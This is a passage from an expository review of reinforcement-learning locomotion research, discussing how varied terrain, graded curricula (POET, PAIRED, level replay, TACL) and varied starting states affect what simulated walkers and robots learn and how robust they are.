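When the terrain varies, one worker may get an easy course and another a nearly impossible one, so a single worker's gradient partly reflects how hard its course happened to be. Averaging gradients over many workers helps reduce this effect because the average covers many courses.

Heess and colleagues first tested DPPO on three tasks without obstacles. In two of them, the walker and the humanoid only had to move forward. Each round used 64,000 time steps for the walker and 128,000 for the humanoid. DPPO performed about as well as TRPO, an older method that sets a hard limit on how much the policy can change, and adding workers shortened training considerably. DPPO also took less time than their own implementation of A3C, another parallel method. They warned that a fair comparison was difficult because the algorithms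 ran on different code bases.

Most researchers have since adopted a form of PPO that clips the probability ratio instead of penalising KL divergence, so the policy gains nothing by pushing the ratio beyond a set range. Schulman and colleagues compared the two forms on seven simulated control tasks, with a score of 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result. Clipping scored 0.82 at its best setting, and the adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74. With neither, the average fell to −0.39, largely because of one task. The gap between the two forms may matter less than it seems, because *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped version exactly. The algorithm has changed less since 2017 than the scale of the simulations. *Watch Your Step* (2026), for instance, describes a humanoid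 controller that learns with clipped PPO from 8,192 simulated environments at once.

### Computing time

Irpan (2018), a critic, gave the best-known estimate of the computing time used in the 2017 experiments. Irpan wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that Heess and colleagues trained their policies with 64 workers for over 100 hours, and put the total at 6,400 CPU hours, which is almost nine months on a single processor.

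The multiplication is right, but it assumes, as Irpan states, that one worker means one CPU. If each worker used several processor cores, the true figure would be higher. Heess and colleagues do not give the number of workers or the training time for the obstacle courses in their text, and it is unclear whether the 100 hours were for one policy or several. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

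Irpan used the figure as an example of how much experience deep reinforcement learning needs. CPU hours are only an indirect measure of that, because they also depend on the speed of the simulator and the network updates. He made a broader and stronger criticism by comparing the 2017 results with a 2012 system by Tassa and colleagues. That system controlled simulated bodies by using the physics engine to plan each movement as it went along. It needed no training and ran on much older hardware, and Irpan thought its movements compared well with those from 2017. He acknowledged that the planner had a large advantage because it could use the simulator to look ahead. A trained policy has to act without this lookahead, but it needs very little computation once training is over.

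### The walker and the quadruped

The planar walker learned a stable gait, jumped over hurdles and gaps, and walked over or crouched under platforms. By the end of training, it could clear hurdles nearly as tall as its body. Heess and colleagues report that these skills appeared reliably across random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so runs with different seeds differ in their initial weights, exploratory movements and courses.

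The quadruped's behaviour also varied little between seeds. It jumped upwards to get over hurdles and forwards to cross gaps, sometimes with surprising accuracy, and it turned left or right to get around walls. On one set of courses, where some obstacles were avoidable and others required climbing or jumping, it learned to walk around the avoidable ones and climb where it had to. This is perhaps the most interesting result for a reward based on forward speed, because the same reward produced opposite responses depending on the terrain.

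Variable terrain was hard for the quadruped, whose legs are short compared with the bumps and dips, even though it looks like the easiest of the courses. The quadruped still learned to cross it in ways that Heess and colleagues call reasonably robust. A terrain's difficulty depends on the agent's body, so the same range of terrain can be an easy starting point for one agent and close to impossible for another.

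Schulman and colleagues trained a humanoid to run towards a target that moved to a new random position every 200 steps or whenever the humanoid reached it. Their humanoid turned because its target had moved, whereas the quadruped, whose goal always lay straight ahead, turned because a wall was in the way.

These results are fairly good evidence that skills can emerge without specific rewards. The walker and quadruped acquired these skills repeatedly, and neither body's reward formula contains a term for jumping or turning. Heess and colleagues cite computer animation work from 2010 and 2012 in which optimisation had already produced movement that adapted to terrain without step-by-step instructions. They note that nearly all of these methods built in substantial knowledge of the problem, and that many also relied on recorded human movement. The new result in 2017 was how far a generic learning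 algorithm could get with a plain reward and relatively little built-in structure.

### The humanoid

The humanoid's results were much less consistent. Runs that differed only in their random seed produced markedly different behaviour. Some learned more slowly or reached a lower final return, which suggests that they had got stuck in a local optimum. Others performed about equally well with different movements, so they had probably found alternative solutions to the same task.

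Heess and colleagues attribute this to the humanoid's many joints, which give it many odd ways to satisfy the reward. They describe some of the gaits as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". In DeepMind's announcement of the work, they also acknowledge that movements learned from scratch often do not look human, which is to be expected when the reward gives no credit for looking human. The possibility of getting stuck is more troubling, because a stuck agent does badly even as measured by the reward. This happens on flat ground too. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), one of the sources from which Heess and colleagues adapted their rewards, warns that an agent that cannot yet walk may learn only to stand still or dive forward slowly.

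For every terrain, Heess and colleagues obtained several humanoid policies that performed well and moved in a visually pleasing way. They do not say how many runs this took, and the method would be much more dependable if it took ten than if it took a hundred. The results therefore show that the skills can emerge in a body this complex, but not how often a run will produce them.

According to Heess and colleagues, learning on the humanoid tends to be sensitive to the reward function, the termination rule, the initial weights, the algorithm and the way the agent explores. This is in tension with their hope that varied terrain would make such details matter less, but does not refute it. The humanoid might have been even more sensitive on flat ground, and they did not compare flat and varied terrain. Reda, Tao and van de Panne later found in *Learning to Locomote* (2020) that many of the same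 choices strongly affect whether simulated bodies learn to move at all.

Heess and colleagues built two test courses to see how well the humanoids coped with unfamiliar conditions. The courses had terrain with rather different statistics from the training terrain, along with see-saws and random pushes to the torso that the agent could not sense in advance. From watching the humanoids, the researchers judged them to be moderately robust, but they report no success rates and no comparison with humanoids trained on flat ground.

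### Rising hurdles and mixed hurdles

Heess and colleagues also ran two controlled comparisons. The first tested whether the order of difficulty mattered. One planar walker trained on courses with high and low hurdles in random order, while another trained on courses where the range of heights rose gradually along the track. At intervals during training, both walkers attempted two test courses, one with low hurdles and one with tall ones. The walker trained on the gradually harder courses improved faster.

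This is probably because a beginner gets much more successful practice per episode when the hurdles are sorted by height. Suppose a course has ten low hurdles and ten tall ones, and a beginner clears every low one but no tall one. If the order is random, it will clear about one hurdle on average before a tall one stops it. If the hurdles are sorted from low to tall, it will clear ten. The walker also reaches the tall hurdles only once it can get past the low ones, so the task gets harder as the walker improves, and no one has to decide when to make it harder.

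Heess and colleagues wrote, when introducing this experiment, that training on very tall hurdles alone would hardly work, but they did not train a walker that way. Both walkers in the comparison met easy and hard hurdles, so the result concerns the order of the hurdles, not whether a range of difficulty is necessary. They also emphasised the speed of learning. If the walker on mixed hurdles eventually caught up, the ordering saved computing time without changing what the walker could learn.

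### Hurdles and flat ground

The second comparison tested robustness. Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers and quadrupeds on either a flat course or hurdles, then tested them in conditions neither group had met in training. The researchers changed the friction of the ground, scattered rubble on it, sloped it up or down, or altered the strength of the actuators that drive the joints. The agents could not observe these changes directly and could only react to their effects.

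The policies trained on hurdles tended to do better, and Heess and colleagues report a notable advantage "in some cases". This is a weaker claim than saying that training on hurdles makes policies robust in general.

The size of the advantage is also hard to judge because they report average returns normalised separately for each test condition. If the better policy's return is set to 1, for example, returns of 50 and 100 look the same as returns of 500 and 1,000, even though in the first case both policies may be falling over almost immediately. Average return also combines speed and stability, so a fast policy that sometimes falls could score as high as a slower one that never does.

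Both comparisons rely on representative policies, and Heess and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. This matters because luck plays a large role in reinforcement learning. In one of Irpan's experiments, three of ten runs with identical settings failed at the simple task of balancing a pendulum. He also cites Henderson and colleagues' finding that even five seeds per method may be too few to establish a difference. Luck is probably a smaller problem here than for the humanoid, since the walker and quadruped behaved similarly across seeds. But two runs can both learn to jump and still differ considerably on slippery ground.

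Training on hurdles is both more varied and harder than training on flat ground, and it forces the body to lift its feet and recover from awkward landings. Those habits would help on rubble even if every training hurdle had been the same height and in the same place. Separating the effect of variety from that of the obstacles would require a third group trained on a single fixed hurdle course. If that group did as well as the one trained on varied hurdles, the benefit would come from the obstacles themselves and not from the variation.

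### How much variety was necessary

The same uncertainty affects the results on jumping and turning. Heess and colleagues trained many of their policies on one terrain type at a time, and these policies still learned the skill their terrain required. Learning to jump therefore requires an obstacle and a suitable range of difficulty, but apparently not a wide mixture of terrains.

Training on a mixture of terrains may have other benefits. An agent that meets both walls and hurdles has to learn when to turn and when to jump, as the quadruped did on the courses with different obstacles. It might also learn each skill faster or perform it more reliably after practising the others. Heess and colleagues trained some agents on mixtures but don't report how they compared with agents trained on one terrain, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

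Heess and colleagues expected that richer environments would probably improve the quality and robustness of behaviour and make it easier to learn, but they wrote, "we do not claim that environmental variations will be sufficient". The experiments support this caveat, since the agents also had dense rewards, direct readings of the terrain and a network design that sped up learning.

### Sensitivity to the reward

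Heess and colleagues did not test their suggestion that varied terrain makes behaviour less sensitive to the exact reward. Their reward formulas differed between bodies, so comparing the results cannot separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the body.

Later work on robots gives some indirect, mixed evidence. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) describes a two-legged robot that learned to walk over randomised terrain in simulation. The paper reports that terrain diversity did more than reward tuning to encourage robust and non-aggressive movement, which is close to what Heess and colleagues predicted. But this observation comes from building one system, and the robot's reward still had three components, including a penalty for hitting the ground with the connecting rods in its legs.

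*Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) tested the effect of the reward directly by training simulated six-legged robots with three combinations of a task reward, penalties and a style reward for moving like a reference gait. Without the style reward, the robot drifted off course even on flat ground. The policy trained with all three parts coped with the hardest terrain late in training, although the one without penalties did better at first. The choice of reward clearly still mattered when the terrain was varied. But all three policies trained on difficult terrain, so the experiment cannot show whether the differences would have been larger after training on flat ground.

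## How graded difficulty makes hard skills learnable

Terrain can vary in kind (hurdles, gaps, stairs) and in difficulty (low hurdles, tall hurdles). The kinds of obstacles determine which skills an agent has a reason to learn. A policy-gradient update can only reinforce a movement that the agent has already tried with some success, so whether the agent can begin to learn those skills often depends on variety in difficulty.

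Suppose that an untrained walker clears a tall hurdle once in 100,000 attempts and that each update uses a batch of 1,000 attempts. The probability that a batch contains any success is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 0.01$$

so about 99 updates in 100 have no successful leap to learn from. If the same walker clears a low hurdle once in 20 attempts, a batch contains about 50 successes. Practice on the low hurdle also improves the odds on the next one up, since a walker that reliably lifts its feet over 20 centimetres no longer needs a freak sequence of torques to get over 30.

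A hurdle can also be too easy. Let the reward be 1 for clearing it and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the walker's success rate, which also serves as the baseline. A success then has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure an advantage of $-p$, and the average squared advantage is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when the walker succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time, and 0.00001 for the tall hurdle. The most informative hurdles are the ones the walker clears only some of the time, and these get taller as it improves.

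A curriculum arranges training conditions by difficulty. It is implicit if easy and hard cases are just mixed together, and explicit if they are ordered. An implicit curriculum gives the agent successes it would not get from hard cases alone, but many of its attempts are on hurdles that are far too hard or too easy. This is consistent with the 2017 experiments, in which agents learned faster when the hurdles were ordered.

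### A fixed order

In the simplest explicit curriculum, the designer orders terrain settings from easy to hard and trains the agent on each one for a set time or until it reaches a set score. Tidd, Hudson and Cosgun (2020), in *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain*, used a three-stage curriculum for a two-legged robot, with a separate policy for each terrain type. In the first stage, artificial forces on the robot's joints and centre of mass guided its movements while the terrain gradually became more difficult.

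A timed schedule can raise the difficulty before the agent is ready. Raising it only when the agent reaches a score threshold avoids that, but a single sequence of difficulty levels still works poorly when one agent has to learn several terrains, because the agent may master slopes long before stairs.

### Promotion and demotion

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let thousands of simulated four-legged robots progress at different rates, much like players in a video game. All of them shared one policy. The procedure was as follows:

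1. Assign each robot a terrain type and a level, and start it in the centre of a square tile with sides of 8 metres.
2. Give it a random direction and speed to hold for the episode, which lasts up to 20 seconds.
3. If it walks off the edge of the tile, raise its level.
4. If it covers less than half the distance that its target speed requires, lower its level.
5. If it completes the hardest level, send it to a random one.

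For example, a robot with a target speed of 0.3 metres per second should cover 6 metres in 20 seconds. If it heads straight for the nearest edge, it goes up a level after 4 metres, goes down a level if it covers less than 3, and otherwise stays at the same level. The last rule keeps easier terrain in the training data, because a neural network can lose a skill it is no longer trained on.

From the easiest level to the hardest, steps and obstacles increased in height from 5 to 20 centimetres, and slopes went from flat to 25 degrees. After 500 updates, the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs, but climbing stairs and crossing scattered obstacles took longer to learn. By 1,000 updates, robots had reached the hardest level on every terrain. Training the final policy took 1,500 updates with 4,096 robots and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The policy climbed 20-centimetre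 steps almost every time, but its success rate on scattered obstacles fell steadily as the obstacles got taller.

Rudin and colleagues call it essential to start with easier terrain, but they don't report a comparison of training with and without difficulty levels. In a separate experiment that varied the number of robots, they removed the levels, lowered the maximum step height and trained on the whole range at once, and the robots still learned. Ordering terrain by difficulty may therefore matter mainly when the hardest terrain is far beyond an untrained robot's ability.

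*Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses this method to train a 90-centimetre humanoid, on a grid with ten levels of difficulty and 32 columns of terrain, including stepping stones, stairs and plank bridges. A robot moves up a level if it walks more than half a tile while following its speed command well, and moves down if it follows the command poorly. One reset in ten places a robot at a random level, which keeps some robots on the easy levels.

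### Evolving the terrain and the walker together

A ladder of levels assumes that the designer knows which experience prepares a robot for which obstacle. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, made a program search for those steps instead. POET maintains up to 20 pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

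1. *Create courses.* Take courses on which the paired walker scores at least 200 and change their gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness at random. Discard a new course if its starting walker scores below 50 or above 300, and give priority to the most novel of the rest.
2. *Train walkers.* Improve each walker on its own course with evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered copies of a network (512 here) and shifts the weights towards those that score better.
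3. *Transfer walkers.* Try each walker on the other courses, and replace the resident walker wherever a visitor does better.

*Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes two ways to transfer an agent from one course to another. In a direct transfer, the agent attempts the new course without further training, while in a proposal transfer it trains on the new course first.

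The reward is simple. The walker gains points for forward distance and loses a small number for tilting its body and for applying torque. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the episode. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the curriculum was necessary by training new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved, using the same evolution strategies. They did five runs on each course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle. One lowered a foot to the bottom of the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out.

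The reward makes freezing a sensible choice for a beginner. Suppose clearing a gap leads to another 200 points and failing loses 100. With success probability $p$, jumping earns $200p - 100(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds one third. A walker with almost no chance loses about 100 points per jump, so training makes jumping less likely. On a narrow gap that it clears half the time, the same walker gains 50 points per jump. Easier terrain therefore gives the agent successes to learn from, and it can also make the average attempt encourage jumping instead of discouraging it.

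Wang and colleagues tested whether a conventional curriculum would do as well as POET. They started the walker on flat ground and moved the obstacle settings a step closer to those of one of POET's courses each time it scored 200. Each run got as many training steps as POET had used on that course and its ancestors. The curriculum often solved courses in the lowest difficulty class but consistently fell short on the two harder classes. Without transfers, POET solved no course in the hardest class.

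One of POET's lineages shows how a transfer can help. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. Its descendant on a course with small stumps kept tripping in that posture and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349, compared with 309 for a kneeling walker with the same amount of training. Someone designing a simple sequence of increasingly difficult courses would be unlikely to think of using stumps to improve walking on flat ground.

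These comparisons favour POET in some respects. Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those that POET had already solved. The matched budget also left out POET's training on branches that did not lead to those courses, and a full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The direct runs all used evolution strategies, and another algorithm might have explored better. The freezing walkers are still good evidence that a progress reward can work poorly when an untrained walker faces a hard obstacle.

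Zhou and Vanschoren (2022), in *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills*, extended an improved version of POET to a six-legged robot in three dimensions. They report that the method performed well against standard algorithms, including PPO. But those algorithms trained on different, easier terrain, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the curriculum and how much from the terrain.

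### Choosing environments by regret

POET's score limits are a rough test of whether a course is neither too easy nor too hard. Regret gives a more principled one. It is the difference between the best return that any policy could get in an environment and the return that the agent actually gets. If $U_c(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in an environment with settings $c$, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} U_c(\pi') - U_c(\pi)$$

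An invented example with three gaps shows why this is useful.

| Gap | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, already mastered | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wider, but possible | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Impossible | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Uniform random sampling would pick the three gaps equally often. Minimax, which selects for the agent's worst result, would pick the impossible gap. A method that selects for high regret would pick the wider gap, where the agent still has something to learn.

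Regret is hard to calculate because nobody knows the best possible return in a newly generated environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates that return with a second agent. Its method, PAIRED, trains three networks: a generator that creates environments, the main agent (the protagonist), and the second agent (the antagonist). Both agents attempt each environment several times. Estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

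The generator gets no reward for an impossible environment because both agents fail. If the reward also favours quick solutions, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest environment that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, since the antagonist finishes easy tasks faster. Once the protagonist has learned that task, the generator has to find a harder one.

The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents fail at a tall hurdle, the estimated regret is zero even if a better policy could clear it. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither side can improve, but they acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach one.

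In grid-maze tests of PAIRED, the generator placed the walls, the goal and the agent. On two hard human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials on the first and 18% on the second. Agents from minimax training succeeded in 10% of trials on the first and none on the second, and agents trained on random layouts never succeeded on either. Random layouts rarely contain long corridors, so those agents had seldom had to follow one.

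### Replaying useful levels

PAIRED has to learn how to build environments, which is a hard problem in itself. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, left the generator alone and only changed how often each level came up. Their method needs nothing more than the ability to recreate a level from its random seed. Before each episode, it either tries a new level or repeats an old one. The probability of repeating level $i$ is

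$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{n - n_i}{\sum_j (n - n_j)}$$

The first part favours levels with high scores, with rank 1 given to the highest score. With $\beta = 1$ and three levels, it gives them probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. The second part favours levels the agent has not tried for a while, since their scores are out of date. $n$ is the number of episodes so far, $n_i$ is the episode in which level $i$ last came up, and $\rho$ sets the balance between the two parts.

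A level's score is the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return. The score is low on a level that is far too hard, because the agent fails every time and soon predicts failure correctly. It is also low on a level the agent always completes, and high on one where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which matches the $p(1-p)$ argument. Prediction error isn't the same as regret, but it serves a similar purpose and doesn't need a second agent. A later paper, *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), uses the same replay rule.

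*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) combined this kind of selection with evolution. Its method, ACCEL, evolves levels with high estimated regret, somewhat as POET evolves courses. ACCEL selects levels only for high regret, without POET's priority for novelty, but its levels still became more complex. It also trains a single agent to handle all of its levels, whereas POET produces a collection of specialists, each suited to one course.

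*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that ACCEL trained on POET's walking task for 2.07 billion simulation steps, less than 0.5% of what POET used, and that its agents solved many levels of comparable difficulty. Parker-Holder and colleagues caution that the comparison is imperfect. POET fixes the random seed of each course, so its walker only has to solve one exact arrangement of obstacles, while ACCEL's agents face new arrangements generated from the same settings.

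### Automatic selection against random sampling

Random sampling takes almost no effort, so an automatic curriculum is worth using only if it works clearly better. Minimax selection did not in Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments. During training, the longest routes its agents learned to solve were about as long as those solved by agents trained on random layouts. Using a population of generators and agents, the study's closest approximation to POET, made no difference. On a simple test with 50 scattered blocks, the minimax agents did significantly worse than the others.

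A second experiment by Dennis and colleagues, with a one-legged hopping robot, shows the cause. Adversaries applied extra torques to the robot's joints, and their maximum strength increased over the first 300 rounds. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, it made the task impossible and drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. An adversary trained to produce high regret kept the task solvable.

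Better selection rules don't always help. PAIRED's advantage in the mazes appeared mainly on the difficult layouts, and agents trained on random layouts also did well on the simplest tests. Jiang and colleagues found significantly better generalisation than with uniform sampling on 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated video games, but did not establish an improvement on the other six. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that a method that looks for terrain where performance is changing fastest did poorly on the walking task when the number of adjustable terrain settings rose from two to eight.

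Researchers are still working on the estimates, for instance in *No Regrets* (2024) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). A selection rule that misjudges difficulty can lose most of its value, as a recent experiment with legged robots shows.

### Curricula for individual paths

Terrain levels work well for stairs, where a higher step is usually harder. On an irregular map, the difficulty also depends on the robot's route, because it may approach the same platform head-on or at an awkward angle. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, therefore graded the difficulty of paths. Their method, TACL, repeats four steps:

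1. Send robots along random paths, and record whether they reach each waypoint in time.
2. Train a neural network, the evaluator, to predict failure from the shape of the ground on one stretch of path, the stretch before it and the turn between them.
3. Move waypoints around the map at random, mostly keeping changes that bring the predicted risk of failure closer to a moderate target.
4. Train the policy on the resulting paths.

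The target range stays the same throughout. As the policy improves, the evaluator rates familiar terrain as less risky, so the paths move towards taller platforms and harder angles.

Liu and colleagues first compared TACL with random paths on a map of platforms and blocks between 5 and 60 centimetres high. After 16,000 rounds of training, TACL's policy succeeded in 94.54% of platform-climbing trials, averaged over all heights, compared with 39.57% for random paths. The policy trained on random paths rarely climbed platforms higher than about 30 centimetres. Both policies used the same reward and learning algorithm, so the gain of 55 percentage points came from the choice of paths.

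Removing the part of TACL that compresses terrain shapes into a compact code cut the evaluator's accuracy from 92.5% to 67.3%. Without it, the policy's success rate on another set of random paths fell from 94.6% to 47.4%, not far above the 35.2% achieved by training on random paths.

A second map had four kinds of obstacle, each with ten levels of difficulty. On this map, Liu and colleagues also tested a handmade curriculum, with paths and a progression designed for an earlier robot parkour system. The table gives success rates on new examples of the hardest level, early in training (after 5,000 rounds) and at the end (after 50,000).

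| Obstacle | Handmade, early | Handmade, end | TACL, early | TACL, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94% | 82% | 18% | 98% |
| Gaps | 78% | 30% | 24% | 96% |
| Parkour course | 81% | 62% | 4% | 47% |
| Hurdles | 93% | 89% | 72% | 96% |
| Average | 86.5% | 65.75% | 29.5% | 84.25% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the final averages, where TACL leads by 18.5 points. But the handmade curriculum did slightly better after 5,000 rounds than TACL did after 50,000, so a designer who stopped training then would have got a comparable policy in a tenth of the rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that performance under the handmade curriculum later declined because the policy adapted too closely to the curriculum's fixed paths.

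Mixing difficulties was not enough for these obstacles. Random paths led to no successes, even though the map included every level from easy to hard.

TACL had a much larger advantage when robots approached platforms from many directions, with 98.42% success against 58.68% for the handmade curriculum. This gap combines the effects of graded difficulty and varied practice, because TACL's robots had practised varied approaches while the others had followed set paths. Adding random approach angles to the handmade curriculum would show how much of the gain came from grading difficulty.

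### Moving the design work to the terrain

One objection is that a curriculum only moves manual work from the reward to the terrain. Someone who decides to raise the steps from 5 to 20 centimetres, and to make a robot cross its tile before it moves to harder terrain, is still guiding what the robot learns. Automatic curriculum methods remove some of these decisions, but not all.

| Method | What the designer still chooses | What the program decides |
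|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Terrain types, ranges, order and pace | Details of each course |
| Terrain levels | Terrain types, range of each level, promotion and demotion rules | When each robot changes level |
| POET | Adjustable obstacle settings, size of changes, score limits | Order and combination of obstacles |
| PAIRED | Adjustable features of the environment | Layout and difficulty |
| Prioritised level replay | The level generator | Which levels to repeat |
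| TACL | The map and the target range of risk | Paths and their order |

The objection is correct that the work doesn't disappear, because every method in the table needs a space of environments that contains useful intermediate steps. If all the hurdles on a map are too tall, no selection rule can find an easy one. Dennis and colleagues also accept that automatic design may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test environment or can list the important cases.

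Still, designers have practical reasons to adjust the terrain rather than the reward. They can compare a step height with the stairs in the building where the robot will work. The right weight for a reward term that penalises sudden changes in joint targets is much harder to judge. Terrain can also be easier to reuse. Rudin and colleagues trained several other robots on their terrains, including the two-legged Cassie, though Cassie needed an additional reward for standing on one foot to learn to walk.

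Training with a curriculum still requires reward design. Rudin and colleagues used nine reward terms, although they kept them the same on all terrains. Even with terrain levels, Chen and colleagues found that a reward for closely following the commanded speed left their humanoid standing in front of the hardest obstacles, the same freezing that Wang and colleagues saw in their walkers. To address this, Chen and colleagues added a bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the command, so the robot could slow down to cross an obstacle and still earn the bonus.

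The designer can even build the solution into the environment. Liu and colleagues say TACL did worse on the parkour course because the course requires a particular manoeuvre that automatic sampling rarely finds, whereas the handmade paths led the robot through it. The waypoints in those paths showed how to cross the obstacle almost as directly as an extra reward term would have.

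## Why varied training makes behaviour robust

A curriculum mainly affects whether an agent can learn a skill. When several behaviours would work, variety in training also affects which one the agent learns. A gait that earns the most reward on flat ground may do badly on a mixture of terrains, in which case training on the mixture favours a different gait. This is the simplest reason to expect varied training to produce robust behaviour.

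### Average return over many environments

As before, $U_c(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. Training on a family of environments tries to raise the average over the family:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[U_c(\pi)\big]$$

Training in one fixed environment is the special case in which $c$ never changes. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define robustness by taking the policy that does best on this average and testing it on contexts from a different distribution:

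$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{eval}}}\big[U_c(\pi^*)\big], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi)$$

A context, such as a heavy torso, stays fixed for a whole episode, while noise, such as gusty wind, changes at every step. An agent can find out during an episode that its torso is heavy, but it can't predict the next gust.

Suppose a walker could learn either of two gaits. Gait A is a low, fast shuffle that earns a reward of 10 on flat ground and 2 on rough ground. Gait B lifts the feet higher and earns 9 on flat ground and 8 on rough ground. Training only on flat ground favours A. Training on an even mixture of flat and rough ground, with the same reward formula, favours B because it averages 8.5 and A averages 6.

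If a share $q$ of the episodes is on rough ground, gait A averages $10 - 8q$ and gait B averages $9 - q$. B is better when $q$ exceeds one seventh, or about 14%. If only 5% of episodes are on rough ground, A still averages 9.6 to B's 8.95, and the agent learns a gait that fails whenever the ground is rough. A gait can have a high average reward despite a serious weakness in a rare condition. Mixing terrains can also narrow the gap between good and bad gaits. When $q$ is near one seventh, the two gaits earn almost the same, and a small change to the reward could determine which one the agent learns.

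Ice is not in the mixture, so B will do better there only if the habits that help on rough ground, such as lifting the feet and keeping the body over them, also help on ice. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether varied training prepares an agent for conditions outside the mixture.

### Varied starting states

The starting posture is one of the easiest things to vary. In the standard Gym tasks, every episode starts from almost the same posture, and several tasks end the episode soon after a fall, so the agent experiences only states close to its usual path. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that walkers trained this way walked very well from an upright start, but a small push made them fall and they couldn't get up. A simulated swimmer couldn't turn back once its heading had changed.

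Rajeswaran and colleagues then redesigned the tasks. The walker started some episodes lying face down, and the swimmer started in random directions. After training, the walker could get up and the swimmer could turn back. But the researchers had also removed the rules that ended episodes early, changed masses and joint strengths, and altered the rewards. The walker's new reward, for example, penalised a torso far from the desired height. With that penalty and no early ending, a fallen walker can earn more reward by learning to get up, even if it never starts on the ground.

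In a narrower comparison, Rajeswaran and colleagues separated some of these changes. They trained walkers and hoppers in three ways: with early termination, without it but from a narrow range of starting states, and from varied starting states. They trained the swimmer, which has no early termination, in only the last two ways. They then pushed the walkers and hoppers for half a second, or turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each travelled. All the agents began the test in the same state, and none had met such disturbances in training. Varied starting states gave the best results. Since the last two training conditions appear to differ only in the starting states, this is fairly good evidence that varied starts help an agent recover. This is probably because a fallen walker is in much the same position as one that starts on the ground, so the agent has already practised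 what to do after a push.

Reda and colleagues measured how the benefit changes with the width of the starting range. They drew each joint's starting angle at random from a fraction $\kappa$ of its full range, where 0 means the same posture every time and 1 means any angle the joint allows. They tested policies trained from a single starting posture at several widths, and compared them with policies trained at each test width.

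| Body | Width $\kappa$ in the test | Trained at the same width | Trained at width 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, planar) | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

At width 0.5, the walker trained from varied starts scored nine times as much as the one trained from the single posture. HalfCheetah did not benefit from varied starts. Reda and colleagues suggest that the ant and HalfCheetah are stable after a fall and soon settle into similar positions wherever they start, so varied starts give them little new experience. That would explain the HalfCheetah result, but the ant trained from one posture scored only about half as much as the one trained from varied starts. The hopper's scores at widths 0.5 and 1 are identical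 to two decimal places in both columns, which may be a misprint, so the table above uses only its score at 0.3.

The walker's score falls from 2,459 with a fixed start to 585 with the widest range of starts, even when it is trained and tested on the same range. Some of this drop reflects a harder test, because a body that starts with its legs tangled loses time before it can walk. Testing policies trained from varied starts on the standard upright start would be a fairer measure of how much varied training lowers the score, but the published scores do not include that comparison.

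### The number of training environments

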